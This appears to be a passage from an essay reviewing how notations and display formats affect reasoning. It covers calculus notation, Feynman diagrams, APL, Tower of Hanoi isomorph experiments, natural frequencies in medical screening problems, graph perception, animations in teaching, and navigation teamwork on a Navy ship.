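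Historians have since questioned both the lag and its cause. Niccolò Guicciardini's *The Development of Newtonian Calculus in Britain 1700–1800* (1989) describes much active research in Britain, and attempts at reform in Scotland and the military schools before the Cambridge students began theirs. Britain also differed from the Continent in more than notation. Its mathematicians were strongly attached to geometry, while leading Continental figures such as Leonhard Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange held salaried posts at royal academies. In 1797 Lagrange replaced Leibniz's d's with the prime in f′(x), a mark much closer to Newton's dot, with no obvious harm to French mathematics. Newton's dots may have made some work harder, but they are unlikely to have held back British mathematics by themselves.

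### Feynman diagrams

Physicists in the 1940s who wanted to calculate how particles scatter had to add up a term for each order in which the events in between could happen. In a simplified case, two particles exchange a third. Either the first emits it and the second absorbs it, or the other way round. Write ω for the energy of the exchanged particle and q for the energy it transfers. Apart from factors common to both, the two orders contribute

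1/(2ω(q − ω)) and −1/(2ω(q + ω)).

Two particles can interact by exchanging a third, which either one can emit and the other absorb. An older method of calculation used a separate term for each of these two orders, 1/[2ω(q − ω)] and −1/[2ω(q + ω)], where q is the energy transferred and ω is the energy of the exchanged particle. If q is 3 and ω is 5, the terms are −1/20 and −1/80, which add up to −1/16. Richard Feynman drew a single picture for both orders, two lines joined by a third. In his rules, the joining line stands for a single term, 1/(q² − ω²), which gives −1/16 directly.

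One diagram with four junctions can replace 24 orders of events, and one with eight can replace 40,320, so the reduction outgrows any constant factor. But the number of diagrams also grows. Physicists need 1, 7, 72, 891 and then 12,672 diagrams to calculate the electron's magnetism at successive levels of precision, and they use computers for the last group.

In his 1965 Nobel lecture, Feynman recalled meeting a physicist named Slotnick who had spent six months on a calculation that Feynman had done in one evening, and for a more general case. Feynman is the source of the story, and he was both the inventor of the method and its most practised user, so the difference in time is hardly typical. Still, both men were experts working on the same problem at the same time, which makes the comparison closer than one between a Roman with a counting board and a Victorian clerk.

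In *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), the historian David Kaiser found that most early users of Feynman diagrams learned them from someone who already used them, even after written rules were published. Feynman's first presentation of the diagrams, to leading physicists in 1948, mostly confused the audience. Freeman Dyson, who had learned the method from Feynman in person, published step-by-step rules in 1949 and proved that the method agreed with the more algebraic ones of Julian Schwinger and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga. Young researchers whom Dyson had coached at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton then taught the diagrams to students at their next posts. In the Soviet Union, where physicists could get the journals but seldom met the Americans, the diagrams caught on later. People who worked near Dyson were also more likely to have problems that the diagrams could solve, which may account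 for part of the pattern.

Kaiser also found that research groups drew the diagrams differently and used them for different purposes. Some applied them to nuclear forces, where Feynman's method of calculation was known to fail. The method relies on each more complicated diagram contributing less than the last. Schwinger later remarked that Feynman's diagrams were "bringing computation to the masses". The praise is a little backhanded, since he credited the diagrams with letting more people calculate but not with letting them understand more physics. The diagrams can even hinder understanding, because they look like records of particles' paths. Each one stands for a term in a sum, and the prediction comes only from the total.

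### Iverson's five properties

Kenneth Iverson, who designed the programming language APL, tried to work out what good notations have in common. He gave his answer in the lecture he delivered on receiving the 1979 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Iverson (1979), in *Notation as a Tool of Thought*, lists five properties and illustrates them in APL:

- A notation should make it easy to express what comes up in a problem. In APL, ⍳5 produces the list 1 2 3 4 5, and +/ adds up a list. So +/⍳5 gives 15, the number of atoms in a triangular layer of a crystal with five rows. To stack such layers into a pyramid, one adds up the running totals with +/+\⍳5, which gives 35.
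- It should be suggestive. Adding five 2s is +/5⍴2, or 10, and multiplying them is ×/5⍴2, or 32. As only one sign differs, the user can see that powers are to multiplication what multiplication is to addition.
- It should keep detail out of the way. If P is a list of prices and Q a list of quantities, P+.×Q is the total bill, however long the lists are.
- It should be economical. APL has no special symbol for the sum of the first n whole numbers, because two more general symbols already express it.
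- It should lend itself to formal proof. To prove that "and" gives the same result in either order, one can print its table for 0 and 1 and check that it is symmetrical about the diagonal.

On the third property, Iverson cites Babbage, who thought that algebraic signs help reasoning because of the "quantity of meaning compressed into small space."

Iverson complained that ordinary mathematical notation is neither universal nor executable. Its meaning changes with the topic, the author and the immediate context. sin²x means the square of sin x, but sin⁻¹x usually means the angle whose sine is x, not 1 divided by sin x. A computer can't run a page of textbook mathematics, but it can run an APL expression, so someone can try the expression on a hundred cases before attempting a proof. Programming languages are universal and executable, but Iverson thought most of them were even worse tools of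 thought than mathematical notation. Lean, in which each statement has one definite meaning, partly addresses both complaints.

APL won a small, devoted following. Lipton, who taught it to beginners at Yale in the early 1970s, recalls that it could describe a computer processor in very few lines, though the lines "might be close to unreadable". None of Iverson's five properties directly concerns how easily people can read what others have written, which matters a great deal when the writer is not there to explain it.

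### Forgotten notations and simultaneous changes

Most of the notations people remember are the ones that survived, and a history that covers only those will make nearly every change look like an improvement. Lipton mentions one that didn't survive, in which John von Neumann wrote f(((x))) and the number of brackets changed the meaning of f. Frege's notation for logic, published in 1879, laid out each formula in two dimensions. Later logicians adopted his ideas but wrote them in lines, in a style that came from Giuseppe Peano and Bertrand Russell. Frege's case suggests that a notation shouldn't be judged by the importance of the ideas first written in it.

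Hindsight also makes it easy to overlook the strengths of notations that were replaced. De Meyer (2021), in a review of Chrisomalis's book *Reckonings*, observes that round numbers, the most common numbers in written texts, are shorter in Roman numerals. For example, 1000 is written as M.

The other difficulty is that notations seldom changed alone. The new numerals spread through Europe during the same centuries as commercial schools, printed textbooks and larger trading firms, and each of these encouraged the others. When Cambridge adopted Leibniz's d notation, its students also got French textbooks and the French methods in them. Feynman's diagrams come closest to a fair comparison, because physicists had two methods for the same calculations and a proof that the methods agreed. But those who took up the diagrams usually also had a good teacher. Separating the effect of the notation from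 that of the teaching would have required giving similar people the same problem in different forms, and nobody did that with the merchants of 1400 or the physicists of 1949.

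## Experiments that give people the same problem in different formats

Psychologists can compare formats by giving several versions of one problem to similar people, or to the same people in varying order. The versions are isomorphs, meaning they have the same possible positions and legal moves, so a solution to one solves them all. The experimenters measure how long people take, how many moves they make and how often they break the rules. They call a large difference between versions the representational effect. It must come from the presentation, because the formal problem never changes.

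### A waitress with three rules

In the Tower of Hanoi, each of the three objects can be in any of three places, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible positions. Zhang and Norman set the puzzle in an eccentric restaurant, where a waitress has put a large, a medium and a small order on one plate in front of the middle of three customers. She has to get the large one to the customer on the left and the small one to the customer on the right, leaving the medium one in the middle. She can use only one hand, and has to follow three rules:

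1. Move only one object at a time.
2. Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move an object only if it is the largest in its present place.

The shortest solution takes seven moves: large to the right, medium to the left, large to the left, small to the right, large to the right, medium to the middle, large to the left.

In the main experiment, 18 students played three versions of this game, once each:

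- With oranges on plates, they had to remember all three rules.
- With doughnuts on poles, they had to remember only the first two. Nobody can take a doughnut from under another one, so the poles enforced the third rule.
- With full cups of coffee stacked on plates, they had to remember only the first. A cup with another on top of it has to stay where it is, and putting a smaller cup on a larger one would spill the coffee.

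Before each game the students had to recite its stated rules twice without a mistake, so nobody started without knowing them. The average results appear in an earlier report of the same experiment, Zhang (1991), in *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task*:

| Version | Rules to remember | Time (seconds) | Moves | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges | 3 | 131.0 | 19.7 | 1.4 |
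| Doughnuts | 2 | 83.0 | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Coffee | 1 | 53.9 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

Students took about 2.4 times as long on the oranges version as on the coffee version. They made more moves with the oranges and spent longer on each move, about 6.6 seconds compared with 4.7. The differences between oranges and coffee are too large to attribute to chance, but with only 18 students, the difference between doughnuts and coffee could be due to chance. The count of rule violations makes the coffee version look slightly better than it should, because its players had only one rule they could easily break.

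Zhang and Norman suggest two reasons for the difference. Players can check a physical rule by looking, which leaves more working memory for planning. The coffee may also have given them a hint. The small cup can only go on an empty plate, so it helps to get it to its customer first, which leaves only three moves. Players did this in 16 of the 18 coffee games, compared with 11 of the orange games and 10 of the doughnut games. If the hint mattered, some of the benefit came from pointing players towards a good strategy, which other objects might not do.

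Two further experiments, with 24 students each, varied the number of rules from one to four. The fourth rule said that the small and large objects could not share a place unless the medium one was there too. One group played every game with oranges and had to remember all the rules. The other group had to remember only the first rule, because straws, coffee cups and specially shaped tea cups enforced the rest. Games with more rules need more moves, so Zhang divided each student's time by the number of moves in the shortest solution.

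| Rules | Shortest solution (moves) | Seconds per move needed, all rules remembered | Seconds per move needed, other rules built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 7 | 21.5 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 18.5 | 12.5 |

Both groups took about the same time to play the same one-rule game, so they were probably equally able. The group that had to remember the rules took about 1.3 times as long as the other group with two rules, 2.4 times as long with three, and about 1.5 times as long with four. The three-rule ratio was the same in the main experiment, which used different students. So the benefit of not having to remember the rules did not keep growing as the experimenters added more, although four versions of one small puzzle are a poor guide to larger problems.

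The fourth rule doesn't seem to have made the game harder for people who had to remember all the rules. Zhang and Norman think that remembering three or four rules left these players little capacity for planning, so they mostly made whatever moves the rules allowed. A fourth rule allows fewer moves, which leaves fewer chances to make a wrong one.

In their last experiment, 36 students had to remember all three rules in every version, but the objects looked different from one version to the next. Each version used size, position or colour to show the objects' rank, and one of the same three properties to show which "place" each object was in. In one version, the students turned three-sided cylinders to show a different colour instead of moving balls between plates. They were fastest and made the fewest errors when position represented the information. Size was not reliably better than colour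 for showing rank, even though with colour the students had to remember that red outranks green and green outranks yellow. Perhaps that order was so easy to remember that showing rank by size barely helped.

### Monsters and globes

Psychologists had found much larger differences between versions of the Tower of Hanoi before Zhang and Norman tried to explain them. In 1977 John Hayes and Herbert Simon described experiments using puzzles about three monsters holding three globes. The monsters and globes vary in size, and each monster wants the globe that matches its size. In the "move" version, the monsters pass the globes to one another. In the "change" version, each monster keeps its globe and makes it larger or smaller. According to *Thinking With a Mouse* (Lewis and Spoor, 1993), people took less than two minutes on average to solve the ordinary disk puzzle and about half an hour to solve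 the change version.

In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon reported that, in a larger set of versions, the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the ordinary puzzle. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) summarise the explanation in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*. To check a move, the player has to picture some of the globes and monsters. Comparing two globes held by one monster is quicker than comparing globes held by different monsters. In the change version, the player also has to imagine the globe at its new size before comparing it. The more there was to picture, the longer people took to judge whether a single move was legal.

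However, these delays were far too short to account for a ratio of 16 to 1. Difficulty with planning explains the rest. Suppose the medium monster is holding the large globe. To give it the medium globe, a player must first get rid of the large one, and so has to plan two moves together. In the harder versions, applying the rules took up so much working memory that players couldn't do this. They made slow and often illegal moves, and after most of their time had gone, they were as far from the solution as when they started. As they got used to the rules, applying them took less memory. They could then plan two moves together, and reached the solution within about a minute, at about the same speed in every version.

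Kotovsky and Kushmerick reproduced this pattern with a computer model that could hold about five items in working memory. Its moves correlated with people's at 0.70 on average, compared with 0.44 for a program that moved at random. They set some of the model's parameters themselves, so the match isn't independent proof, but the explanation is plausible. It also implies that making each step slightly easier can make the whole problem much easier, if it leaves just enough memory for planning.

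Lewis and Spoor prefer a different explanation, that people find it hard to imagine what the change version will look like after a move because they are used to objects that move but not to objects that change size on command. They therefore let students change the globes on a screen with a mouse. These students solved the change version in about half the time taken by students using pencil and paper. On the ordinary puzzle, students using the screen took longer than those using paper and made more than 40 moves on average, compared with 10.5.

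In the 1985 study, a physical model didn't help untrained players with the change version. They had to work valves to inflate and deflate balloons, and took 19 minutes on average, while a comparison group without the model took 14. Lewis and Spoor argue, reasonably, that the balloons were too slow for people to try things out. But their own comparison group had only six people and took 42 minutes, three times as long as the 1985 comparison group. Ratios such as 16 to 1 evidently depend on the players and how the experimenters run the session, as well as on the version.

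### A screening test in percentages and in counts

The puzzles show that presentation matters, but few people need to rearrange a monster's globes. Many do need to know what a medical test result means. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, begin with a problem of this type:

One per cent of women aged forty who attend routine screening have breast cancer. If a woman has breast cancer, the probability that her mammogram will be positive is 80%. If she does not have it, the probability is 9.6%. A woman's mammogram is positive. What is the probability that she has breast cancer?

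Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer as

(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 ÷ 0.103, or about 7.8%.

In an older study that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite, 95 out of 100 physicians put the probability between 70% and 80%.

The same problem is easier when it is stated in counts. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 have a positive mammogram. Of the 990 who do not have it, 95 also have a positive mammogram. So 103 women have a positive mammogram, and 8 of those 103, or about 7.8%, have cancer.

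Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies, because a doctor who kept track of patients as they came in would end up with them. The counts have to come from one group and its subgroups. Saying that 80 out of 100 women with cancer test positive, and so do 96 out of 1,000 women without it, also gives counts, but they come from separate groups. Someone who divided 80 by 80 + 96 would get 45%, which is badly wrong. Natural frequencies already reflect how few women have cancer, so the reader doesn't have to factor that in. They also replace three multiplications of decimals with one addition and one division of whole numbers.

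Gigerenzer and Hoffrage analysed several thousand solutions to problems like this by people with no training in statistics. According to the 2023 review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, an average of 22% of answers were correct with probabilities and 48% with natural frequencies. Other researchers have repeatedly found a similar effect. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015), medical students gave correct answers 7% of the time with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies, averaged over four tasks. The effect was largest in the first task, where the figures were 1% and 59%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that practising physicians reached the right answer 46% of the time with natural frequencies.

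A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, which pooled the results of many studies, gives lower figures. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports the meta-analysis's estimates as 4% correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so about three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong in the easier format. Weber and colleagues found that many people turned the natural frequencies back into probabilities, perhaps because school had taught them that this was the proper way to do such problems, and so made the problem harder.

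A drawing can help further. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (2021) compared plain text with tree diagrams. The trees divide the whole group into people with and without the disease, then divide each of those groups into people who test positive and people who test negative.

| Format | Correct answers | Median time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
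| Probabilities, text | 6% | 9 min 59 s |
| Probabilities, tree | 22% | 5 min 47 s |
| Natural frequencies, text | 42% | 4 min 13 s |
| Natural frequencies, tree | 60% | 2 min 55 s |

Even with the best format, 40% of the answers were wrong. All of these figures measure only whether the numerical answer was correct, and people can get it by dividing one number by another without understanding why. One could test comprehension by asking how the answer would change if breast cancer were twice as common, which someone who had only learned to divide 8 by 103 couldn't work out. There would then be 20 women with cancer, 16 of them with positive mammograms, and about 94 positive mammograms among the other 980. The answer would rise to 16 ÷ 110, or about 14.5%.

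### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explain the effect partly by evolution. People and other animals have always learned how often things happen by encountering cases one after another, while percentages came into common use only in the nineteenth century. If the mind has evolved ways of reasoning about chance, they probably work on counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compare this to a pocket calculator, which can multiply but will fail if someone enters numbers in a form it wasn't built for.

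The main rival is the nested-sets account, which does not assume an evolved ability and holds that natural frequencies help because they make it obvious how the groups are nested. The 8 women are among the 10 with cancer, and the 10 are among the 1,000. Any other presentation that made the nesting equally clear should help as much.

The two explanations are hard to test against each other because natural frequencies always show the nesting. A good test has to separate the frequency format from the nesting, using either counts from unconnected groups or percentages with a clear picture of the groups. In the strongest version of the evolutionary account, the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby propose that the mind has mechanisms designed to take frequencies as input. On that view, one might expect even unconnected counts to help, while the nested-sets account predicts that they won't.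 But Gigerenzer and Hoffrage make their claim only for natural frequencies, so they don't expect unconnected counts to help either.

Adding a tree diagram to the probabilities raised the success rate from 6% to 22%, so showing the groups helps even without counts. But natural frequencies in plain text did better still, at 42%. Natural frequencies also make the arithmetic much easier, whereas a tree of percentages leaves all the multiplying to the reader, so we don't need an evolved ability to explain this difference either.

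Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, think that the argument between these two accounts has distracted researchers from the people who succeed. A few people solve the problems in percentages without help. Training improves performance with either format, and people who are good with numbers do better. Fenwick and colleagues also mention their unpublished results, in which people with mathematical training did well even with difficult probability formats. They conclude that natural frequencies make certain methods easier for beginners to find, and that people can learn to solve the problems without natural frequencies. This seems the most sensible reading of the evidence, although the rival accounts predict more precisely who will succeed at which problems.

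### Practice and transfer

Practice may remove the disadvantage of a bad format. Chuah, Zhang and Johnson tested this in *Distributed Cognition of a Navigational Instrument Display Task* with four sets of aircraft instruments that give the same information about direction and distance in different ways. People did better with some sets than others at first, but after enough practice they seemed to do about equally well with all four. Chuah and colleagues warn that their task was simple and calm. The differences might come back under pressure in a real cockpit.

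Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave 37 people 12 problems in each of three versions of the Tower of Hanoi, including one with monsters passing globes. The monster version was the hardest overall and the ordinary puzzle was the easiest. People got faster as they went from one version to the next, so something they learned carried over, but afterwards only two of the 37 could accurately describe what the versions had in common.

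What people learn may also depend on the format in which they learn it. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998), in *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*, tested this with three versions of tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses). In the usual version, players try to get three circles in a straight line. In the number version, they take turns to choose from the numbers 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. These are the same game, as one can see by arranging the numbers in a square:

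| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal of the square adds up to 15, and no other set of three numbers in it does. The players in the experiment didn't see this square. In the third version, they chose from nine large circles, each containing two to four small coloured circles, and won by getting three large circles that contained the same colour.

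Ninety students played against a computer that always went first and never let them win. They could force a draw only by choosing corners on their first two moves, which in the number version means even numbers. Each student played one version until they had drawn ten games in a row, and then did the same with another version. The number version took them much longer to learn than the other two. More of them also reached ten draws in it by repeating the same moves every game, with no sign in their written accounts that they knew other moves would work as well. More students found the general strategy with the lines and the colours. Students can see that corners are alike, but nothing about 2, 4, 6 and 8 suggests that they play the same role in this game.

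Students who had started with numbers then reached ten draws with colours sooner than those who had started with colours, but students who had started with colours were slower with lines than those who had started with lines. Zhang and colleagues suspect that students who started with numbers got into the habit of repeating one set of moves, while those who started with colours got into the habit of varying them. The differences in how many students repeated their moves fit this explanation, but with only 15 people in each group, they could be due to chance. If this explanation is right, the students who started with numbers were faster with colours because they had understood less of the numbers game.

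## Experiments with graphs, diagrams, animation and interactive displays

Tic-tac-toe players who used the ordinary grid could see that the corners were alike, and people who sketched the pulley problem could see which rope came next. In both cases, looking replaced some of the reasoning. How much it can replace depends on what people judge well by eye, which statisticians have measured with simple graphs.

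### How accurately people read graphs

Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, listed ten judgements that people make when they read quantities from a graph, and ranked them from most to least accurate:

1. Position along a common scale, such as the heights of dots in one plot
2. Position along matching scales in separate plots
3. Length, direction and angle (as in a pie chart)
4. Area
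5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

They based the lower ranks mostly on earlier psychological research. When people compare two sizes, the ratio they perceive is roughly the true ratio raised to a power that is close to 1 for lengths, smaller for areas and smaller still for volumes. To someone whose power for areas is 0.7, a circle with four times the area of another looks only about 2.6 times as big. Designers can't easily correct for this, because the power varies from person to person.

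Cleveland and McGill tested part of the ranking in two experiments. In the first, 51 people looked at 50 bar charts, each with two marked bars or segments, and estimated by eye what percentage the smaller was of the larger. In some charts both stood on the baseline, so people could compare the positions of their tops. In others, at least one was a segment higher up in a stacked bar, so people had to judge lengths. The typical error, converted back from Cleveland and McGill's logarithmic scale, was between 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points for positions and between 5 and 6.5 for lengths.

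In the second experiment, 51 people saw the same sets of numbers as bar charts and as pie charts. The typical error was about 2 points with bars and 4 with pies, and bars gave the smaller error in 37 of 40 comparisons. People with technical jobs were no more accurate than those without technical experience, so the differences probably don't come from training.

In *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, Heer and Bostock (2010) repeated the bar-chart experiment online, paying 50 people five cents for each judgement. The kinds of judgement ranked in the same order of accuracy as in the original, although people judged lengths better. They also added pie charts and circles of different areas. Areas were harder to judge than angles, as expected, but angles were no harder than lengths. *An experiment in graphical perception* reports a laboratory test of six kinds of judgement, in which people judged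 angles less accurately than lengths. The advantage of position is therefore well established, but it is unclear whether lengths are easier to judge than angles.

A small change to a graph can make a comparison easier. Suppose two bars are 90 and 93 mm long and don't start from the same line. The difference is hard to see, because the smallest difference people notice grows in proportion to the length. If each bar is inside a frame 100 mm long, the empty parts are 10 and 7 mm long, and it is easy to see which is shorter. The frames add no new data, so this is another case of two displays that are informationally but not computationally equivalent.

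Cleveland and McGill didn't think a graph's main purpose was to convey exact numbers, which a table does better. They assumed that a format people read more accurately would also help them notice patterns. That is plausible, but their two experiments tested only how accurately people read the graphs.

### Four data sets with the same statistics

The statistician Francis Anscombe made the best-known case for looking at patterns. In 1973, Scientific American recounts, he worried that his colleagues had learned to think of calculations as exact and graphs as rough. He constructed four sets of eleven points, which NIST's *An EDA/Graphics Example* reproduces. Here are three of them, sorted by x:

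| x | y in set 1 | y in set 2 | y in set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 | 3.10 | 5.39 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 4.74 | 5.73 |
| 6 | 7.24 | 6.13 | 6.08 |
| 7 | 4.82 | 7.26 | 6.42 |
| 8 | 6.95 | 8.14 | 6.77 |
| 9 | 8.81 | 8.77 | 7.11 |
| 10 | 8.04 | 9.14 | 7.46 |
| 11 | 8.33 | 9.26 | 7.81 |
| 12 | 10.84 | 9.13 | 8.15 |
| 13 | 7.58 | 8.74 | 12.74 |
| 14 | 9.96 | 8.10 | 8.84 |

In the fourth set, ten points have an x of 8 and y values between 5.25 and 8.84, and the remaining point has an x of 19 and a y of 12.50.

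In all four sets, the average x is 9, the average y is 7.5, the correlation is about 0.82, and the best-fitting straight line is y = 3 + 0.5x. But the four scatter plots look very different. The first is a loose cloud around a rising line. The second is a smooth curve that rises and then starts to fall. The third is an almost perfect straight line with one point far above it. The fourth is a vertical column of points with one point far to the right, which alone determines the slope of the fitted line.

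The statistics leave out information that the plots show. The table includes this information, but it takes more effort to find. To find the curve in set 2, a reader can subtract each y from the next and notice that the differences shrink steadily from 1.64 to 0.12 and then turn negative. Cleveland and McGill suggest that people get the same information from a scatter plot by seeing the slopes between points. As evidence, they drew one set of x and y values as pairs of bars. Each value was still easy to read from the height of its bar, but the curve was hard to see.

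Seeing the pattern also improves predictions, which are part of comprehension as defined here. For an x of 20, the fitted line predicts a y of 13 in every set. But continuing the curve in set 2 gives about −1, and leaving out the stray point in set 3 and continuing the line through the other ten gives about 10.9. Set 4 gives almost no basis for a prediction. The plots don't show why y behaves as it does, or whether the stray point in set 3 is an error or a real result.

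### Animations and still pictures

Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt (2002), in *Animation*, reviewed experiments on teaching people how complex systems work, and found little evidence that animations did better than still pictures, even though movement seems suited to showing processes. Most of the apparent successes came from unequal comparisons. In a 1988 study of problems about speed, for example, one group saw dashed lines moving at different speeds, while the other got a table of distances, times and speeds. A still picture could have shown the distances as lengths. In other studies, only the animation group could control the display or had to predict what would happen next, both of which help people learn even without animation.

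In a 1992 experiment by David Kieras, too, good performance may not have reflected understanding. Students learned to operate an imaginary energy system and diagnose its faults, and those with an animated diagram did best. But they could still look at the diagram during the test, so they may have been reading the answers from it.

Tversky and colleagues suggest that many animations are too fast or too complicated to follow. Painters could watch real horses gallop, but they got the legs wrong for centuries, until photography froze the movement. Beginners who watched animated weather maps noticed whatever was most conspicuous and missed what caused the weather to change. People also tend to think of a continuous process as a series of steps. A row of still pictures lets people compare the steps side by side, while each frame of an animation disappears when the next one arrives.

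In a 1990 study of Pythagoras' theorem, pupils who watched the squares on a triangle's sides change shape continuously did better than those who saw only the main steps. Tversky and colleagues, whose standard for a fair comparison is strict, don't count this as a success for animation, because the continuous version showed intermediate movements that the other version left out. But those movements are what an animation adds. Tversky and colleagues accept that conveying such details more easily would be reason enough to use animations.

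Meta-analyses have found that people learn slightly more from animations than from still pictures, on average. *Does animation enhance learning?* (Berney and Betrancourt, 2016) combined 61 studies with 7,036 participants and found an average benefit of 0.23 standard deviations. At that size, the average learner with an animation would score higher than about 59% of learners with still pictures, compared with 50% if the format made no difference. An earlier meta-analysis of 26 studies, *Instructional animation versus static pictures* (Höffler and Leutner, 2007), found a benefit of 0.37 standard deviations.

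These averages combine learning tasks in which animation helped by very different amounts. *When learning from animations is more successful than learning from static pictures* (Ploetzner, Berney and Bétrancourt, 2021) reports a re-analysis of the 2016 data. Animation had a benefit of 0.65 when people had to learn complicated features of a movement, such as whether something speeds up, but only 0.04 when the details of the movement didn't matter.

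They then tested this with 88 students and a machine made of five moving links. One link turns steadily, and the others convert this into a jerky rotation with three pauses. The students spent two minutes looking at one picture, four pictures or an animation. They then had to pick out the correct motion of each link from four options. After a second viewing of the same material, they did the same for the arrangement of each pair of connected links. (Half the students did the two tests in the opposite order.)

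| Group | Motions correct (out of 5) | Arrangements correct (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| One picture | 1.77 | 3.93 |
| Four pictures | 1.64 | 2.93 |
| Animation | 3.80 | 2.93 |

Guessing would give an average of 1.25 motions, so the students with still pictures had learned very little about how the machine moves. But those with one picture remembered almost perfectly how the parts fitted together, and those with the animation did not. This is convincing evidence that each format suits a different kind of information, but it isn't evidence about comprehension, since students could recognise a motion without knowing what produces it. A better test of comprehension would be to ask how the motion would change if one of the links were longer.

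### Watching, predicting and liking

Computer science teachers have used animations since well before 2000 to show how programs work. These animations, called algorithm visualizations, might show a program sorting bars of heights 5, 2, 4 and 1 from shortest to tallest. The program goes through the bars from left to right, swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, so after one pass they are 2, 4, 1 and 5. A student can watch this without learning much, but a student who has to predict where the tallest bar will end up needs to work out that it will be swapped all the way to the right, whatever the order of the others.

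*A Meta-Study of Algorithm Visualization Effectiveness* (Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko, 2002) analysed 24 experiments and concluded that how students use algorithm visualizations matters more than what the visualizations show. This is consistent with a 1999 study, described by Tversky and colleagues, in which students who watched animations of algorithms learned no more than students who looked at still pictures and predicted what the algorithm would do.

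Interactivity doesn't guarantee this kind of effort. Tversky and colleagues hoped that letting people pause, replay and zoom would overcome the problems of animation. Some later experiments found that controlling the pace helped, but Berney and Betrancourt cite many others in which it made no difference. Perhaps this is because people who pause an animation have time to think but no particular question to think about. Language models can now write interactive displays on request, but a reader may still drag every slider without predicting what will happen.

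How much people like a display is a poor guide to how much they learn from it. *Algorithm Visualization*, a survey of the field, reports that students consistently like these tools, but only some studies find that the tools improve understanding, while others find no significant difference. Tversky and colleagues note that people like three-dimensional graphs but estimate values less accurately from them than from flat ones.

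Feeling that one has understood something is also different from liking the display. Berney and Betrancourt describe a possible "illusion of understanding", in which an animation makes a process so easy to follow that people don't think hard about how its parts are related. To measure this, an experiment has to ask people how well they think they have understood and then test them, because neither liking scores nor test scores alone can reveal it.

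Performance during a lesson can be a misleading guide to how much people have learned. In experiments from the early 1990s on a computer help system, people who learned from animations finished the training faster than people who learned from text, but were slower in the test. A week later, the text group had improved and the animation group had got worse.

### How many variables a display can show

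On a flat page, position can show only two variables. A third has to be shown by a property that people read less accurately, such as a circle's area, and a fourth might use shading. These properties can also interfere with one another. Heer and Bostock note that people read position and shape largely independently, but that hue and saturation affect each other. An interactive display can add a variable with a slider, but people then see the views one after another and have to remember the earlier ones, as with an animation.

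Another solution is to draw a separate plot for each pair of variables. That takes 45 plots for ten variables and 4,950 for a hundred, and the pattern may not appear in any of them. For example, suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of its ten switches are up. Even with data on all 1,024 settings, a graph that leaves out just one switch will show no pattern, because for any setting of the other nine, the lamp is on with the missing switch in one position and off with it in the other.

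But a graph of the lamp's state against the number of switches that are up shows the pattern immediately, because the lamp alternates between off and on as the number rises. This two-variable graph works because a person or a program has already found the right quantity to plot. For a system with thousands of interacting parts, such as a neural network, finding that quantity may take most of the effort.

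## Field studies of work shared among people and instruments

In most of these experiments, people worked alone for a short time on problems that had no consequences. At work, people often use instruments they have known for years and share the job with colleagues, and their mistakes can have serious consequences, such as running a ship aground. Some researchers study such work through ethnography: they watch people do their ordinary jobs, record what they say and do, and learn enough about the job to follow it.

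*Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes how the navigation team on a US Navy ship works. Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist, was a civilian researcher at a Navy laboratory and had navigated racing yachts. He planned to study how individuals think at work, and realised only after his first study period at sea how much of the thinking was shared among the team.

### Fixing a ship's position

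On the open sea, one person usually navigates alone. Near land the ship needs a new position every few minutes, which can be too much for one person, so a team takes over. Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, outlines the cycle, which the team usually repeats every three minutes:

1. A crew member gives the signal over the intercom.
2. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through telescopic sights. They read each landmark's direction from a scale and report it.
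3. A recorder on the bridge writes the bearings in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. A plotter sets each bearing on a tool like a protractor and draws a line through that landmark on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross.
5. Meanwhile, another crew member measures the depth of the water.

The plotter always draws three lines, although two are enough to give a position. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, explain that the third line makes mistakes visible. Suppose there is a lighthouse due north of the ship, a chimney due east, and a tower 2 km north and 2 km east. The tower's bearing is 045 degrees, but the recorder writes 054. Instead of meeting at a point, the three lines form a triangle with sides of about 550, 750 and 930 metres. The plotter can see that something is wrong without doing any arithmetic, but can't tell from the triangle which bearing is to blame.

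The bearing taker is less likely to notice an implausible bearing, because it may be just three digits to someone reading a scale through a sight, and the sight shows only part of the scale. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing all 360 degrees, so that bearing takers think about directions and spot implausible numbers. But they warn that people who know what to expect may also misread the scale to match their expectations.

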